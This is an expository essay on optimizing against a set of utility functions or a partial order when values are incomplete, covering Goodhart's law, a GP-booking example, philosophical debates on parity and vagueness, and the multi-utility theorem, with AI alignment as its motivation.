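# Optimizing against a set of utility functions or a partial order when values are incomplete

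## Incomplete values and the problem of optimizing a proxy

Decision theorists usually describe the values of a person or an organisation with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, with better outcomes getting higher numbers. An optimizer is anything that searches the available options for the one with the highest number, such as a planner with a spreadsheet, a firm chasing a sales target, or a program that learns to collect reward. This assumes that the values rank every pair of outcomes, and many philosophers and economists doubt that they always do. If they are right, any single utility function adds rankings that the values lack, and an optimizer will act on those rankings as readily as on the others.

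One response is to give the optimizer several utility functions, each an acceptable way of making the values precise, or only the rankings on which all those functions agree. The optimizer then needs a further rule for choosing, because the functions will often disagree about which option is best. The idea comes from economics and philosophy. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, have adopted it partly because they hope it will help with another problem. A stated objective usually only approximates what people want, and optimizing hard for it can produce outcomes that score well but that people don't want.

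### Rankings with gaps

The formal vocabulary is defined from one relation, "at least as good as". Option X is better than Y when X is at least as good as Y and Y is not at least as good as X. They are equally good when each is at least as good as the other. Most applications assume two properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out. Completeness means that for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. For a finite list of options, these two properties guarantee a utility function, which can be built by ordering the options from worst to best and numbering them from the bottom, with tied options sharing a number. Infinite collections also need some technical conditions. Without completeness, no numbering can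 reproduce the ranking exactly, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, which leaves no way to represent two options that are neither tied nor ranked.

A relation that is transitive but not complete is a partial order. (Mathematicians use that name only when distinct options cannot tie, and call the general case a preorder, but writers on choice often ignore the difference.) For example, "at least as tall and at least as heavy as" ranks many pairs of people, but not a tall, light person and a short, heavy one.

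Preferences are incomplete when some pairs of options are neither ranked nor equally good. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone choosing between a democratic country where she runs a severe risk of poverty and a country that offers material security without political freedom. It also cites empirical work from 2019 and 2023 that found incomplete preferences in actual people. The nature of such a gap in ranking is disputed. It may be vagueness in the word "better", or a distinct relation that the philosopher Ruth Chang calls parity, but on any account it differs from a tie. Not every gap causes trouble, since someone who knows that she prefers one item out of five to all the others can choose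 without ranking the other four.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, found a more theoretical reason to expect gaps in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. Gustaf Arrhenius had proved that certain conditions on such comparisons, each hard to reject, together require a cycle, in which every population is better than the next and the last is better than the first. No complete and transitive ranking can contain a cycle. Eckersley proposes leaving some of the comparisons open, so that no condition is flatly violated. He also proved that at least two pairs must stay unranked. If only one pair were left open, transitivity would rank it through the other comparisons, in the opposite of the order the conditions require.

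### Proxies under pressure

Incompleteness is a feature of the values themselves. A second difficulty arises even for someone whose values are complete, because optimizers usually work on a proxy, a measurable or specified objective that stands in for what people value.

The British government, for example, wanted patients to have good access to a family doctor, and from 2004 it paid practices to offer an appointment within 48 hours. Good access was the value and the 48-hour target was the proxy. Kontopantelis, Roland and Reeves (2010), in *Patient experience of access to primary care*, report that many practices tried to meet the target by substantially cutting the number of appointments patients could book in advance. A patient who wanted to see her usual doctor the following week might now have to ring on the day and take whoever was free. Kontopantelis and colleagues add that this change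 may have contributed to a loss of continuity of care.

The payment made a bad strategy attractive but did not force practices to adopt it, and some did not. Meade and Brown (2006), in *Improving access for patients*, surveyed practice managers in the west of Northern Ireland in 2005 and found that 53 of the 54 practices that took bookings still accepted them more than two days ahead. The area was probably more rural than most of England, and Meade and Brown suspected that some managers overstated their flexibility.

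Incomplete values may not settle whether the target made access worse. Meade and Brown cite an official report in which 13% of patients had not seen a doctor within two days because they preferred to wait, either for a particular doctor or for a more convenient time. If a practice sees patients a day sooner but with less continuity of care, someone whose values do not rank speed against continuity cannot call the result a failure or a success. But if the practice only stops taking advance bookings, and a patient sees an unfamiliar doctor on the same day she would have seen her usual one, she loses continuity and gains no speed. That outcome is worse on any reasonable weighing of the two.

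The Department of Health responded with a scheme that rewarded practices for offering advance booking as well as quick appointments, and checked the results with a patient survey. In the 2007–08 round, 86.2% of patients who tried to get an appointment within two days succeeded, compared with 76.0% of those who tried to book further ahead. These figures do not show whether the second measure repaired the damage, because the survey began only in 2006. The scheme is relevant here because the department replaced a single objective that had gone wrong with more than one.

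The general pattern takes its name from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody relies on them for control. Goodhart's law now usually circulates in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, gave the adage a mathematical form. Let G be the goal, M the measure and ξ the discrepancy between them, so that

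G = M + ξ.

Keeping only the options whose score on the measure M exceeds a threshold, and then raising that threshold, models increasingly strong optimization. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formally defines the harmless case, in which M and the goal G stay positively correlated among the remaining options however high the threshold goes, and the expected value of G climbs towards its maximum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish two worse cases. Over-optimizing M is useless for G under a weak Goodhart's law, while under a strong one the correlation turns negative and further optimization lowers the expected value of G.

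Which case occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy, or how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. An option can score very high because it is very good or because the measure greatly overstates its value. If huge overstatements are much rarer than excellent options, the highest-scoring options are mostly excellent. If huge overstatements are more common, the highest-scoring options are mostly overstated ones, and a more thorough search finds more of them. From here on, "Goodhart failure" means the harmful case, in which optimizing a proxy harder makes the outcome worse by the values the proxy stood for.

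The discrepancy can arise in several ways. *Embedded Agency* (2019) takes over a list of four mechanisms from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for a high score also selects for error.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal among typical options and comes apart from it among extreme ones.
- Causal: someone raises the score by a route that does nothing for the goal, as when a practice closes its advance book.
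- Adversarial: other people learn what the measure is and game it.

The extremal mechanism matters most for what follows. People can't anticipate it from ordinary experience, because the proxy works well on every option anyone has tried. The optimizer leaves that range when it searches for a higher score.

Common methods of training AI systems use a proxy and assume that preferences are complete. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the objective a system learns from is at best a proxy for the true goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the usual objective, a single numerical reward, also cannot represent two options as incomparable. The training data often cannot either. Developers of language models commonly show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict the replies; its predictions then serve as the reward. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon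 (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that the person must pick one answer even when she finds the two incomparable. She may then pick differently on another day, and her choices become indistinguishable to the system from those of someone with a definite preference who makes mistakes. Incomparability is not hard to record if people are allowed to express it. In a simulation where the chooser could keep both options, Benavoli and colleagues recovered two separate utility functions from 100 choices, up to changes of scale that don't affect the choices.

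### Not knowing the right function, and there being none

A designer can arrive at a set of utility functions through uncertainty, when one function states the values correctly but the designer does not know which. The set can also come from indeterminacy, when the values leave some pairs unranked and several functions complete them equally well, so no single function is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes gaps that reflection or observation may close by uncovering an existing ranking from gaps that could be closed in several ways or not at all. Eckersley contrasts an agent that is 70% sure that one outcome is better with a person who is torn between objectives that cannot be traded off. Evidence about the values shrinks a set that comes from uncertainty, and it makes sense to give each member a probability of being correct. When the values are indeterminate,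 further evidence may leave the set unchanged, and such probabilities make no sense because no member is correct. In practice the sources mix. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) lists real indecision, an observer's partial knowledge of someone else's preferences, and groups whose members each have a complete ranking although the group has none. In all these cases the designer may end up with the same set of functions and the same problem of how to act on it.

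### Five options and two utilities

The running example, which uses invented numbers, is a medical practice considering changes to its booking system. There are two acceptable ways to make "good access" precise. The function u1 gives most weight to speed, and u2 gives most weight to seeing the same doctor. Both are admissible utility functions, meaning acceptable ways of making incomplete values precise, and together they form the admissible set. (In statistics, "admissible" instead describes an option that no other option dominates.) Each number is an overall score for an option, not a measurement of speed or continuity alone.

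| Option | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q: keep the present system (the status quo) | 4 | 4 |
| A: same-day appointments only | 20 | 1 |
| B: every patient waits for a named doctor | 1 | 10 |
| C: hire another receptionist | 5 | 5 |
| E: a clumsier version of A | 19 | 0 |

C scores 5 and Q scores 4 on both functions, so C is better than Q however one makes the values precise. A and B are unranked because A scores 20 to B's 1 on u1, while B scores 10 to A's 1 on u2. Both functions also rank A above E. These two rankings make up the whole partial order, leaving the other eight of the ten possible pairs unranked. Economists have shown that, under suitable conditions, a set of utility functions can represent any partial order in this way.

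The gaps in the ranking are not ties. A and Q are unranked against each other. If they were equally good, then C, which is better than Q, would also be better than A. But A and C are unranked against each other too.

Averaging the utility functions fills the gaps, but it requires a weight that the values do not supply. If u1 has weight w, between 0 and 1, and u2 has weight 1 − w, then A scores 1 + 19w and B scores 10 − 9w, so A scores higher whenever w exceeds 9/28, or about 0.32. The practice should therefore prefer named doctors if w is 0.3 and same-day appointments if w is 0.35. The example gives no basis for choosing between these weights, or for treating a point on u1 as worth the same as a point on u2, since each function fixes only its own scale. A designer who picks a weight has gone back to a single utility function and has let that choice of weight decide the hard cases.

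### What a set would have to achieve

Does replacing one objective by a set prevent Goodhart failures, or does it leave the optimizer with nothing it may do in unfamiliar cases?

A second utility function can reveal losses that the first one misses. In the table, an optimizer given only u1 would move the practice from Q to A, and the fall from 4 to 1 on u2 would go unrecorded. Eckersley hoped for more than this. He recommended that AI systems in high-stakes uses should not have completely ordered objectives, and he conjectured, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would not try to disempower others unless those others threatened a wide range of objectives. But a second function helps only where its errors differ from those of the first. If u1 and u2 both leave out the patients who cannot use a telephone, an option can score well on both while shutting those patients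 out, and adding more functions with the same omission would not reveal the problem. A set that states incomplete values correctly deals with incompleteness by construction, but it protects against bad proxies only where its members do not all share the same errors.

The pessimistic answer starts from the same disagreements. Functions that rank ordinary options alike may disagree about strange ones, so the partial order is likely to rank the fewest pairs where the optimizer has the least experience. Eckersley conceded that an agent facing an unranked pair is "left torn and unable to act", but it may have to act anyway. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, stressed that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. For the practice in the example, keeping the present system is also a choice, and the partial order ranks it neither above nor below A. An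 optimizer that halted at every disagreement would cause few Goodhart failures, but avoiding failures by not acting would not make it useful. The rules for acting on a set therefore have to be judged by what they still allow the optimizer to do, and by how much protection remains when every function in the set has missed the same thing.

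## When neither option is better and they are not equal

In the booking example, hiring another receptionist (C) is better than keeping the present system (Q), but neither C nor Q is better or worse than offering only same-day appointments (A). Philosophers use trios like this to argue that two options can be unranked without being equally good. Most agree that such cases at least seem to occur, but they disagree about why. An optimizer needs a different objective depending on whether the values themselves are incomplete, the word "better" is vague, or a ranking exists but nobody knows it.

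### The small-improvement argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes its main example from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. A person could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better for her. Call the legal career L and the musical career M, and let L+ be the same legal career with an extra £100 a year. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), set out the argument in roughly this form:

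1. L is not better than M, and M is not better than L.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than M.
4. Therefore L and M are not equally good.

The conclusion also assumes a form of transitivity, that whatever is better than one of two equally good options is better than the other. If L and M were equally good, L+ would be better than M because it is better than L, and this contradicts premise 3. Similarly, if two people are exactly equally tall and one grows a millimetre, she is now taller than the other. Since an extra £100 a year does not settle the choice between law and music, the two careers were not equally good. By premise 1, neither is better than the other, so none of the three ordinary relations holds between them.

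The improvement has to be small, because with another £100,000 a year the legal career might well be better than the musical one, and premise 3 would fail. The size of the improvement needed to make one option better measures how wide the gap is, and it can depend on which option is improved. In the booking example, A would need 9 more points on each function to become better than B, the named-doctor system, but B would need 19 more on each to become better than A.

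Early versions of the argument concerned preferences. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Raz, Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to value in the 1980s, and Ruth Chang later gave it its name. The version about preferences is easier to defend. If a person prefers L+ to L but, after thinking it over, has no preference between M and either of them, her preferences have a gap, and an optimizer that follows her preferences should reproduce that gap. The version about value is open to the objection that one career may be better for her even if she cannot see that it is.

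The argument can also be used to tell a gap from a tie. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents built as optimizers cannot make this distinction. Some combine their objectives into a weighted sum, which ranks or ties every pair. Others discard an option only if a rival is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both survive this test, because only the second provides cake, although nobody finds the choice hard. Two baskets of fruit between which a shopper is indifferent can also survive. The problem comes from treating each objective, such as cost or safety, as if it ranked the options overall. An admissible utility function does rank them overall, and every acceptable one puts preventing the Holocaust first. Two options are tied when all the admissible functions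 score them equally, and unranked when some functions favour one and some the other. Wang's objection therefore applies only if the designer fills the set with raw objectives instead of acceptable ways of weighing them.

### A ranking that nobody knows

Epistemicists hold that one option is always better than, worse than, or equal to the other, but that people sometimes cannot tell which. If L or M is better, premise 1 is false. If they are equal, premise 3 is false, and the extra £100 makes law the better career. On this view, the argument mistakenly treats the failure to find a ranking as evidence that there is none.

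Some support for a complete ranking comes from language. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl have argued that comparatives in natural language never leave gaps: if each of two things can be compared with itself in some quality, then one has at least as much of that quality as the other. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, reply with an imaginary society in which social standing depends only on the family tree. Ancestors stand higher than their descendants, and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. Neither of two cousins then stands higher, and they are not equal, though nothing about their standing is vague or unknown. A language could evidently contain such a comparative even if English does not, and Hájek and Rabinowicz add that theorists may need "better" as a technical term with gaps, however the everyday word works.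 Even if Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl are right about ordinary speech, it does not follow that apparent gaps are due to our ignorance of the ranking, because a complete ranking might instead be vague.

The usual objection to epistemicism is that more information does not seem to help. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who depended on him. As Wang observes, the student could know exactly what he would contribute to the war and exactly how his mother would fare, and still find the choice hard. An epistemicist can answer that the student would still not know how the two outcomes rank. But then there is a fact about which is better that no amount of learning about the options will reveal. Wang describes epistemicism as a minority position.

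If one complete ranking is correct but unknown, the optimizer should have a probability distribution over complete rankings. In the booking example, the weight w becomes the probability that u1 is correct, so averaging the scores is no longer arbitrary, provided the designer can also compare the two scales. The optimizer would also have a reason to gather evidence before choosing. This approach works well for ordinary ignorance, such as not knowing how much a particular patient minds seeing a stranger. But it works badly if the correct ranking is unknowable, because no evidence could change w, and the designer would have no better grounds for choosing a probability than for choosing a weight.

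### Incomparability and parity

Raz concluded from the small-improvement argument that the two careers are incomparable, since neither is better, they are not equal, and no other comparison holds between them. (Many writers use "incommensurable" for any pair that is neither ranked nor equal, and leave open whether some further relation holds.) He also gave a reason to expect incomparability in some parts of life. Suppose somebody offers a woman a large sum to leave her husband for a month, and she is indignant. Raz held that refusing to compare the value of companionship with that of money is part of what it is to have such a relationship. He did not think that companionship is worth more than any amount of money, since people who choose money are not acting against reason. Chang objects that incomparability of this kind then depends on which social conventions a person takes part in.

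Raz's view fits a partial order better than a set of utility functions. A set can reproduce the gaps in the ranking, but its members then serve only to represent those gaps. Each function assigns companionship a price in money, and on Raz's account no such price is an acceptable way to make the woman's values precise. The optimizer would therefore learn nothing about her from finding that 90% of the functions favour the money.

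Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that the options in these cases are comparable, even though neither is better and they are not equal. She proposes a fourth relation, "on a par". Unlike equal options, two options on a par have an evaluative difference between them, but it favours neither.

Chang uses the chaining argument to show that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative. The argument uses a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before and the last is plainly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, because Mozart is better. Chang claims that when two things are very different in kind, a small change in one respect cannot make them incomparable if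 they were comparable before. So the second-to-last sculptor is also comparable with Mozart, and the same step can be repeated back to Michelangelo. Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore comparable, and since none of the three ordinary relations holds between them, there must be a fourth.

Reasoning of this form often fails. One hair never seems to make the difference between being bald and not, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that Chang's series relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with" in the same way. Chang anticipated a worry about vagueness, but Elson thinks her defence addresses only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. If he is right, the chaining argument does not establish parity. Mozart and Michelangelo could still be comparable, and many people feel that they can be compared roughly.

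Parity and incomparability leave the same gaps in a partial order, so an optimizer that uses only the order will treat them alike. They differ in whether a choice between such options can be justified and in how to represent them. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that we cannot represent parity by giving each option a range of values instead of one number and treating options as on a par when their ranges overlap. The booking example shows one problem with this method. A's scores run from 1 to 20, and those of E, the clumsier version of A, run from 0 to 19. Because the ranges overlap, the method would treat A and E as on a par, although A is better on both functions. A set of functions keeps the information that the two options' scores rise and fall together, but ranges discard it.

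Parity also causes trouble inside a familiar test for improvement. Under the usual Pareto principle, a change is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Many authors write "not worse" in place of "at least as good", and Hedden shows that with parity this wording produces cycles. Take two sisters, and let M+ be a slightly better paid version of M. Suppose that each legal career is on a par with each musical one, and write the elder sister's career first:

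- (L, L+) beats (M+, L), because the younger sister does better and the elder does no worse.
- (M+, L) beats (M, M+), because the elder does better and the younger does no worse.
- (M, M+) beats (L+, M), because the younger does better and the elder does no worse.
- (L+, M) beats (L, L+), because the elder does better and the younger does no worse.

The fourth comparison leads back to the first outcome. Complete utility functions avoid this cycle because an outcome that is not worse on such a function is at least as good. If members of the set can themselves leave some outcomes unranked, the designer must require "at least as good" rather than "not worse".

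### Vagueness in the word "better"

John Broome thinks the apparent gaps are only vagueness. His chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection uses a standard theory on which a vague word has many acceptable sharpenings, or ways of making it precise. A statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them and borderline if it is true on only some. On every sharpening of "better", L is better than M, worse than M, or exactly as good. Which of these holds varies between sharpenings, so none of the three is definitely true. The small-improvement argument requires premises 1 and 3 to be true, but on this view they are only borderline.

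Broome's best-known argument for this view uses what he calls the collapsing principle. Suppose that law is definitely not better than music, while music is a borderline case of being better than law. Music then has the stronger claim to be better, and Broome found it puzzling that this should not make it better. Under the principle, music is definitely better than law, because Y is definitely better than X whenever X is definitely not better than Y and it is not definite that Y is not better than X.

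The collapsing principle would rule out real gaps. Suppose we compare one legal career with a range of musical careers, from miserable to superb, and Raz is right that a zone in the middle contains musical careers that are definitely neither better nor worse than the legal one, nor equal to it. "Better" is vague, so the zone should have no sharp upper edge. Just above it there should be musical careers that are borderline cases of being better than the legal one, though the legal one is definitely not better than them. By the collapsing principle these careers are definitely better, so they are not borderline, and the edge is sharp after all. If the edge must be blurred, there can be no such zone, and the middle of the range contains only musical careers for which it is vague whether they or the legal career is better.

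Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, gives a counterexample to the principle. When he chooses a holiday, he prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and cares about nothing else. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, while France might count as better than Ireland. By the principle, France is then definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning makes China definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

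Broome now concedes that the principle is not true in every case, but he still thinks it may hold in common ones, because Elson's preference is contrived and does not contain a gap of the kind Raz described. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, denies that the principle yields the contradiction but still rejects the principle as implausible. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) weaken the conclusion from "definitely better" to "definitely either better or equally good", which avoids the counterexample and still excludes real gaps. Broome sees no independent reason to believe the weaker version. The argument is now much weaker, because its main premise is either false as a general rule or hard to motivate.

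The vagueness view doesn't depend on the collapsing principle. Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases without it. Everyone already accepts that words like "better" are vague, so anyone who wants to add incomparability or a fourth relation has to say what the addition explains. Broome himself now relies more on gradation. As the musical career improves through the middle of the range, it seems to come closer and closer to being better than the legal one. Vagueness explains this because the musical career is better on more and more sharpenings. If it is simply false throughout that range that either career is better, there are no such degrees unless the theory adds them in some other way.

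Chang replies in the same collection that explaining these cases as vagueness makes the choices too easy. People can settle whether a borderline bald man is bald by stipulating that he counts as bald, and nothing of substance remains to be decided. But someone torn between investment banking and interior design can't settle her choice by stipulating what "better career" means. This reply works best against the view that the vagueness is purely verbal. Chang allows that language and substance may be closer than the reply assumes, and a person who decides how much security matters to her relative to art may be doing more than adjusting a definition.

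An optimizer can use the sharpenings as its admissible utility functions, but the boundaries of that set are usually vague. Suppose the practice allows only blends of u1 and u2 in which the weight on u1 is between about 0.35 and 0.7. Every blend in that range favours A over B, so A is better. If a weight of 0.3, which favours B, is also acceptable, the two are unranked. There may be no fact about whether 0.3 is acceptable, but the programmer still has to choose a boundary, which the optimizer will treat as exact. A wide set may omit rankings that the values support, while a narrow one may include rankings that they don't support.

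### More than one permissible ranking

Wlodek Rabinowicz defines value relations in terms of the preferences that people may reasonably have. One career is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and two careers are equally good if everyone ought to be indifferent between them. Law and music are on a par if a person may prefer law to music and may also prefer music to law. Formally, he takes the class of all permissible preference orderings and counts law as better than music when every ordering in the class ranks law above music.

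All three premises of the small-improvement argument are then true. Every permissible ordering puts L+ above L, since nobody has reason to turn down an extra £100 for the same work. Some orderings put M above L+, and others put L above M. Hájek and Rabinowicz explain that we should expect this variety when options do well on different criteria and there is some latitude in weighing them. One person may care more about security and another about art without either making a mistake.

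Rabinowicz's account allows more relations than Chang's four. A person can prefer L, prefer M, be indifferent, or leave the pair unranked. Any combination of these four attitudes might be permissible as long as at least one is, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations. Rabinowicz reserves "incomparable" for the relation in which leaving the pair unranked is the only permissible attitude. He regards all 15 as logical possibilities but does not claim that they all occur.

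Johan Gustafsson has objected that Chang's argument about value can be repeated for preferences. If it succeeds there too, there is a fourth attitude besides preferring one option, preferring the other, and being indifferent, and Rabinowicz's account can no longer explain parity with ordinary preferences alone. Broome asks why a permissible ordering cannot contain a cycle. Rabinowicz cannot answer that betterness has no cycles, because he defines betterness by the permissible orderings. In *Value relations revisited* (2012), he responds to objections to his model by reinterpreting preferring one thing to another as favouring it more, a relation that cannot form a cycle. This matters in practice because no utility function can represent an ordering with a cycle in it.

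This account comes closest to the admissible set that the booking example uses. Each complete permissible ordering has a utility function, and the class of permissible orderings has definite members, though its sharp boundary is a simplification. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) argues against Broome that the two phenomena can occur together, and adds vagueness to the model. It may then be unclear whether some ordering is permissible, so the programmer again has to decide where to put the boundary. Hájek and Rabinowicz also acknowledge that a defender of vagueness could adopt their whole formal model and read the orderings as sharpenings. An optimizer given the same set would find the same partial order under either reading.

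Hájek and Rabinowicz use the model to account for gradation, which Broome thought only vagueness could readily do. It is hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, but perhaps a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still over Schumann, and no trouble over Salieri. Hájek and Rabinowicz measure this gradation by the proportion of permissible orderings that favour one option, and call an option "almost better" than another when nearly all of them favour it. They also give more weight to orderings that balance the criteria more reasonably. These weights obey the mathematics of probability, but they are not the probability that an ordering is correct.

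An optimizer might seem able to use such proportions to act where the functions nearly agree. The difficulty is that "almost better" is not transitive. In Hájek and Rabinowicz's smallest example there are three permissible orderings of four options:

| Place | First ordering | Second ordering | Third ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Bottom | 4 | 3 | 2 |

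Two of the three orderings put option 2 above option 1, two put 3 above 2, and two put 4 above 3. Yet all three put option 1 above option 4. The same construction works if "almost" requires more than two-thirds agreement, as long as it doesn't require complete agreement. With n options and n − 1 orderings, for each step from one option to the next, all but one of the orderings rank the later option higher, yet all of them rank the last option below the first.

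Hájek and Rabinowicz devised the model for population ethics, where a series of apparent improvements leads from a population with excellent lives to a vastly larger one with lives barely worth living. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that the larger population is better. If some steps are only almost improvements, one can accept that each step looks good and still deny that the last population is better than the first. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the proposal a step forward but argue that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only with serious drawbacks.

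The lack of transitivity matters for an optimizer whether or not it solves that puzzle. With 101 options and 100 utility functions, an optimizer that accepted any change favoured by 99% of the functions could take 100 such steps and finish at an option that every function ranks below the starting point. This would be a Goodhart failure even if none of the functions were mistaken, because the proxy would be near-unanimous support. An optimizer that accepted only changes favoured by every function could not fail in this way, because unanimous betterness is transitive, but it would reject all 100 steps in this example.

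## Representing incomplete values by a set of utility functions

The booking example starts with two utility functions and derives a partial order from them. Designers often need to do the reverse, starting with a person's incomplete preferences and finding a set of utility functions that reproduces them. Such a set exists if the preferences meet the usual conditions of expected utility theory other than completeness, though one of those conditions is harder to accept when preferences are incomplete.

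### The multi-utility theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. A new booking system is a lottery in this sense, because nobody knows exactly how patients will respond to it. The expected utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which a single utility function represents a person's preferences, so that she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Two of the conditions are completeness and transitivity. The other two are:

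- Independence: p is at least as good as q exactly when a mixture of p with any third lottery is at least as good as the same mixture of q with it. If C is at least as good as Q, a coin toss between C and A is at least as good as a coin toss between Q and A.
- Continuity: rankings do not change abruptly in the limit. If p is at least as good as a series of mixtures that come ever closer to q, it is at least as good as q, and the same holds with "at most".

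Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a parallel theory that drops completeness but still provides a utility function. If p is better than q, then p has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility does not show that p is better. An optimizer that maximized this function would respect every ranking in the person's preferences, but it would also rank every pair of options those preferences leave unranked.

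A set of functions recovers the gaps. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that preferences meeting the remaining conditions have a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected value of u under p. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, notes that transitivity, independence and continuity are enough when there are finitely many outcomes, but not generally when there are infinitely many. Dubra and colleagues cover many infinite cases with a stronger form of continuity.

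Under this theorem, p can be strictly better than q even if p scores higher on only one function and the two score equally on the rest. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, identified the narrower class of preferences for which there is a suitably bounded set of functions such that a strictly preferred option always scores higher on every function in the set.

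### Why improvements form a cone

The theorem has a geometric explanation. Moving from one lottery to another takes probability away from some outcomes and gives it to others. Independence implies that only these changes matter. If replacing Q by C is an improvement, then so is moving 10% of the probability from Q to C, whatever happens in the other 90% of cases. Scaling an improvement up or down therefore leaves it an improvement. By transitivity, making one improvement after another is also an improvement. A set of changes with these two properties is a convex cone, a wedge with its point at "no change". Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary.

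For a single utility function, the changes that do not lower expected utility fill half the space, on one side of a flat boundary through the point of no change. With several functions, the changes that lower none of them lie where these halves overlap. Every closed convex cone is an overlap of this kind, so some set of utility functions fits it. For the two booking functions, the overlap is the upper right quarter:

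```
                  change in u2
                       ^
        unranked       |       better
                       |
     ------------------+------------------>  change in u1
                       |
         worse         |      unranked
```

Relative to the present system, hiring a receptionist is a change of (+1, +1), which lies inside the wedge. Offering only same-day appointments (A) is a change of (+16, −3) and having named doctors (B) is a change of (−3, +6), so A and B lie in different unranked quarters.

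A straight line between A and B passes through the wedge, so some gambles between them are better than keeping the present system. A fair coin toss is one of these, with an expected change of (+6.5, +1.5), halfway between A and B. The toss is even better than hiring the receptionist, since its expected scores are 10.5 and 5.5 and C scores 5 on both. Yet neither A nor B is better than C, so the practice would give up C for a gamble that was certain to leave it with something no better.

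Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, argues that incomplete preferences give us a reason to doubt independence. His principle of Negative Dominance holds that one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The principle is hardly controversial for complete preferences. Lederman proves that it conflicts with independence when preferences have enough gaps of a certain kind, and he constructs a consistent theory that keeps the principle and gives up independence. Preferences represented by a set of expected-utility functions always satisfy independence, so someone who accepts Negative Dominance has to reject the multi-utility theorem as an account of rational preference.

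The objection is weaker if one of the two functions is correct and the practice does not know which. The toss then has a higher expected value than C on the correct function, whichever it is, and one of the toss's outcomes is better than C. If the values are indeterminate, neither outcome is better, and it is harder to say what the practice gains by tossing. The disagreement matters in practice because an optimizer that accepts any change with an expected gain on every function can reach A by tossing a coin, and half the time the practice will suffer the loss of continuity that kept A unranked.

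### What the numbers add and what they leave out

Many sets of utility functions can represent the same order. Adding the average of u1 and u2 to the set changes no ranking, because an option that scores at least as high as another on both functions also scores at least as high on their average. Multiplying u2 by ten or adding a constant to it also leaves every ranking the same. Dubra and colleagues showed that two sets represent the same order exactly when they generate the same functions through weighted sums with non-negative weights, added constants and limits.

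The number of functions favouring an option may therefore be uninformative. A designer could add 98 blends of u1 and u2 that lean heavily towards u1, and 99 of the 100 functions would then favour A over B, although the order had not changed. Proportions are informative only if the functions are significant in themselves, for example as the rankings a person may permissibly hold.

The set of utility functions contains more information than its partial order of the five options, since many other numbers would give the same order. On u1, for example, moving from Q to A gains 16 times as much as moving from Q to C, so a sure C is as good as a lottery with a 1/16 chance of A and a 15/16 chance of Q. Economists call information about the relative size of differences cardinal. We can infer it from preferences between lotteries, but not from preferences between sure options, which give only an order.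 Rules that weigh the size of a gain against the size of a loss require this information.

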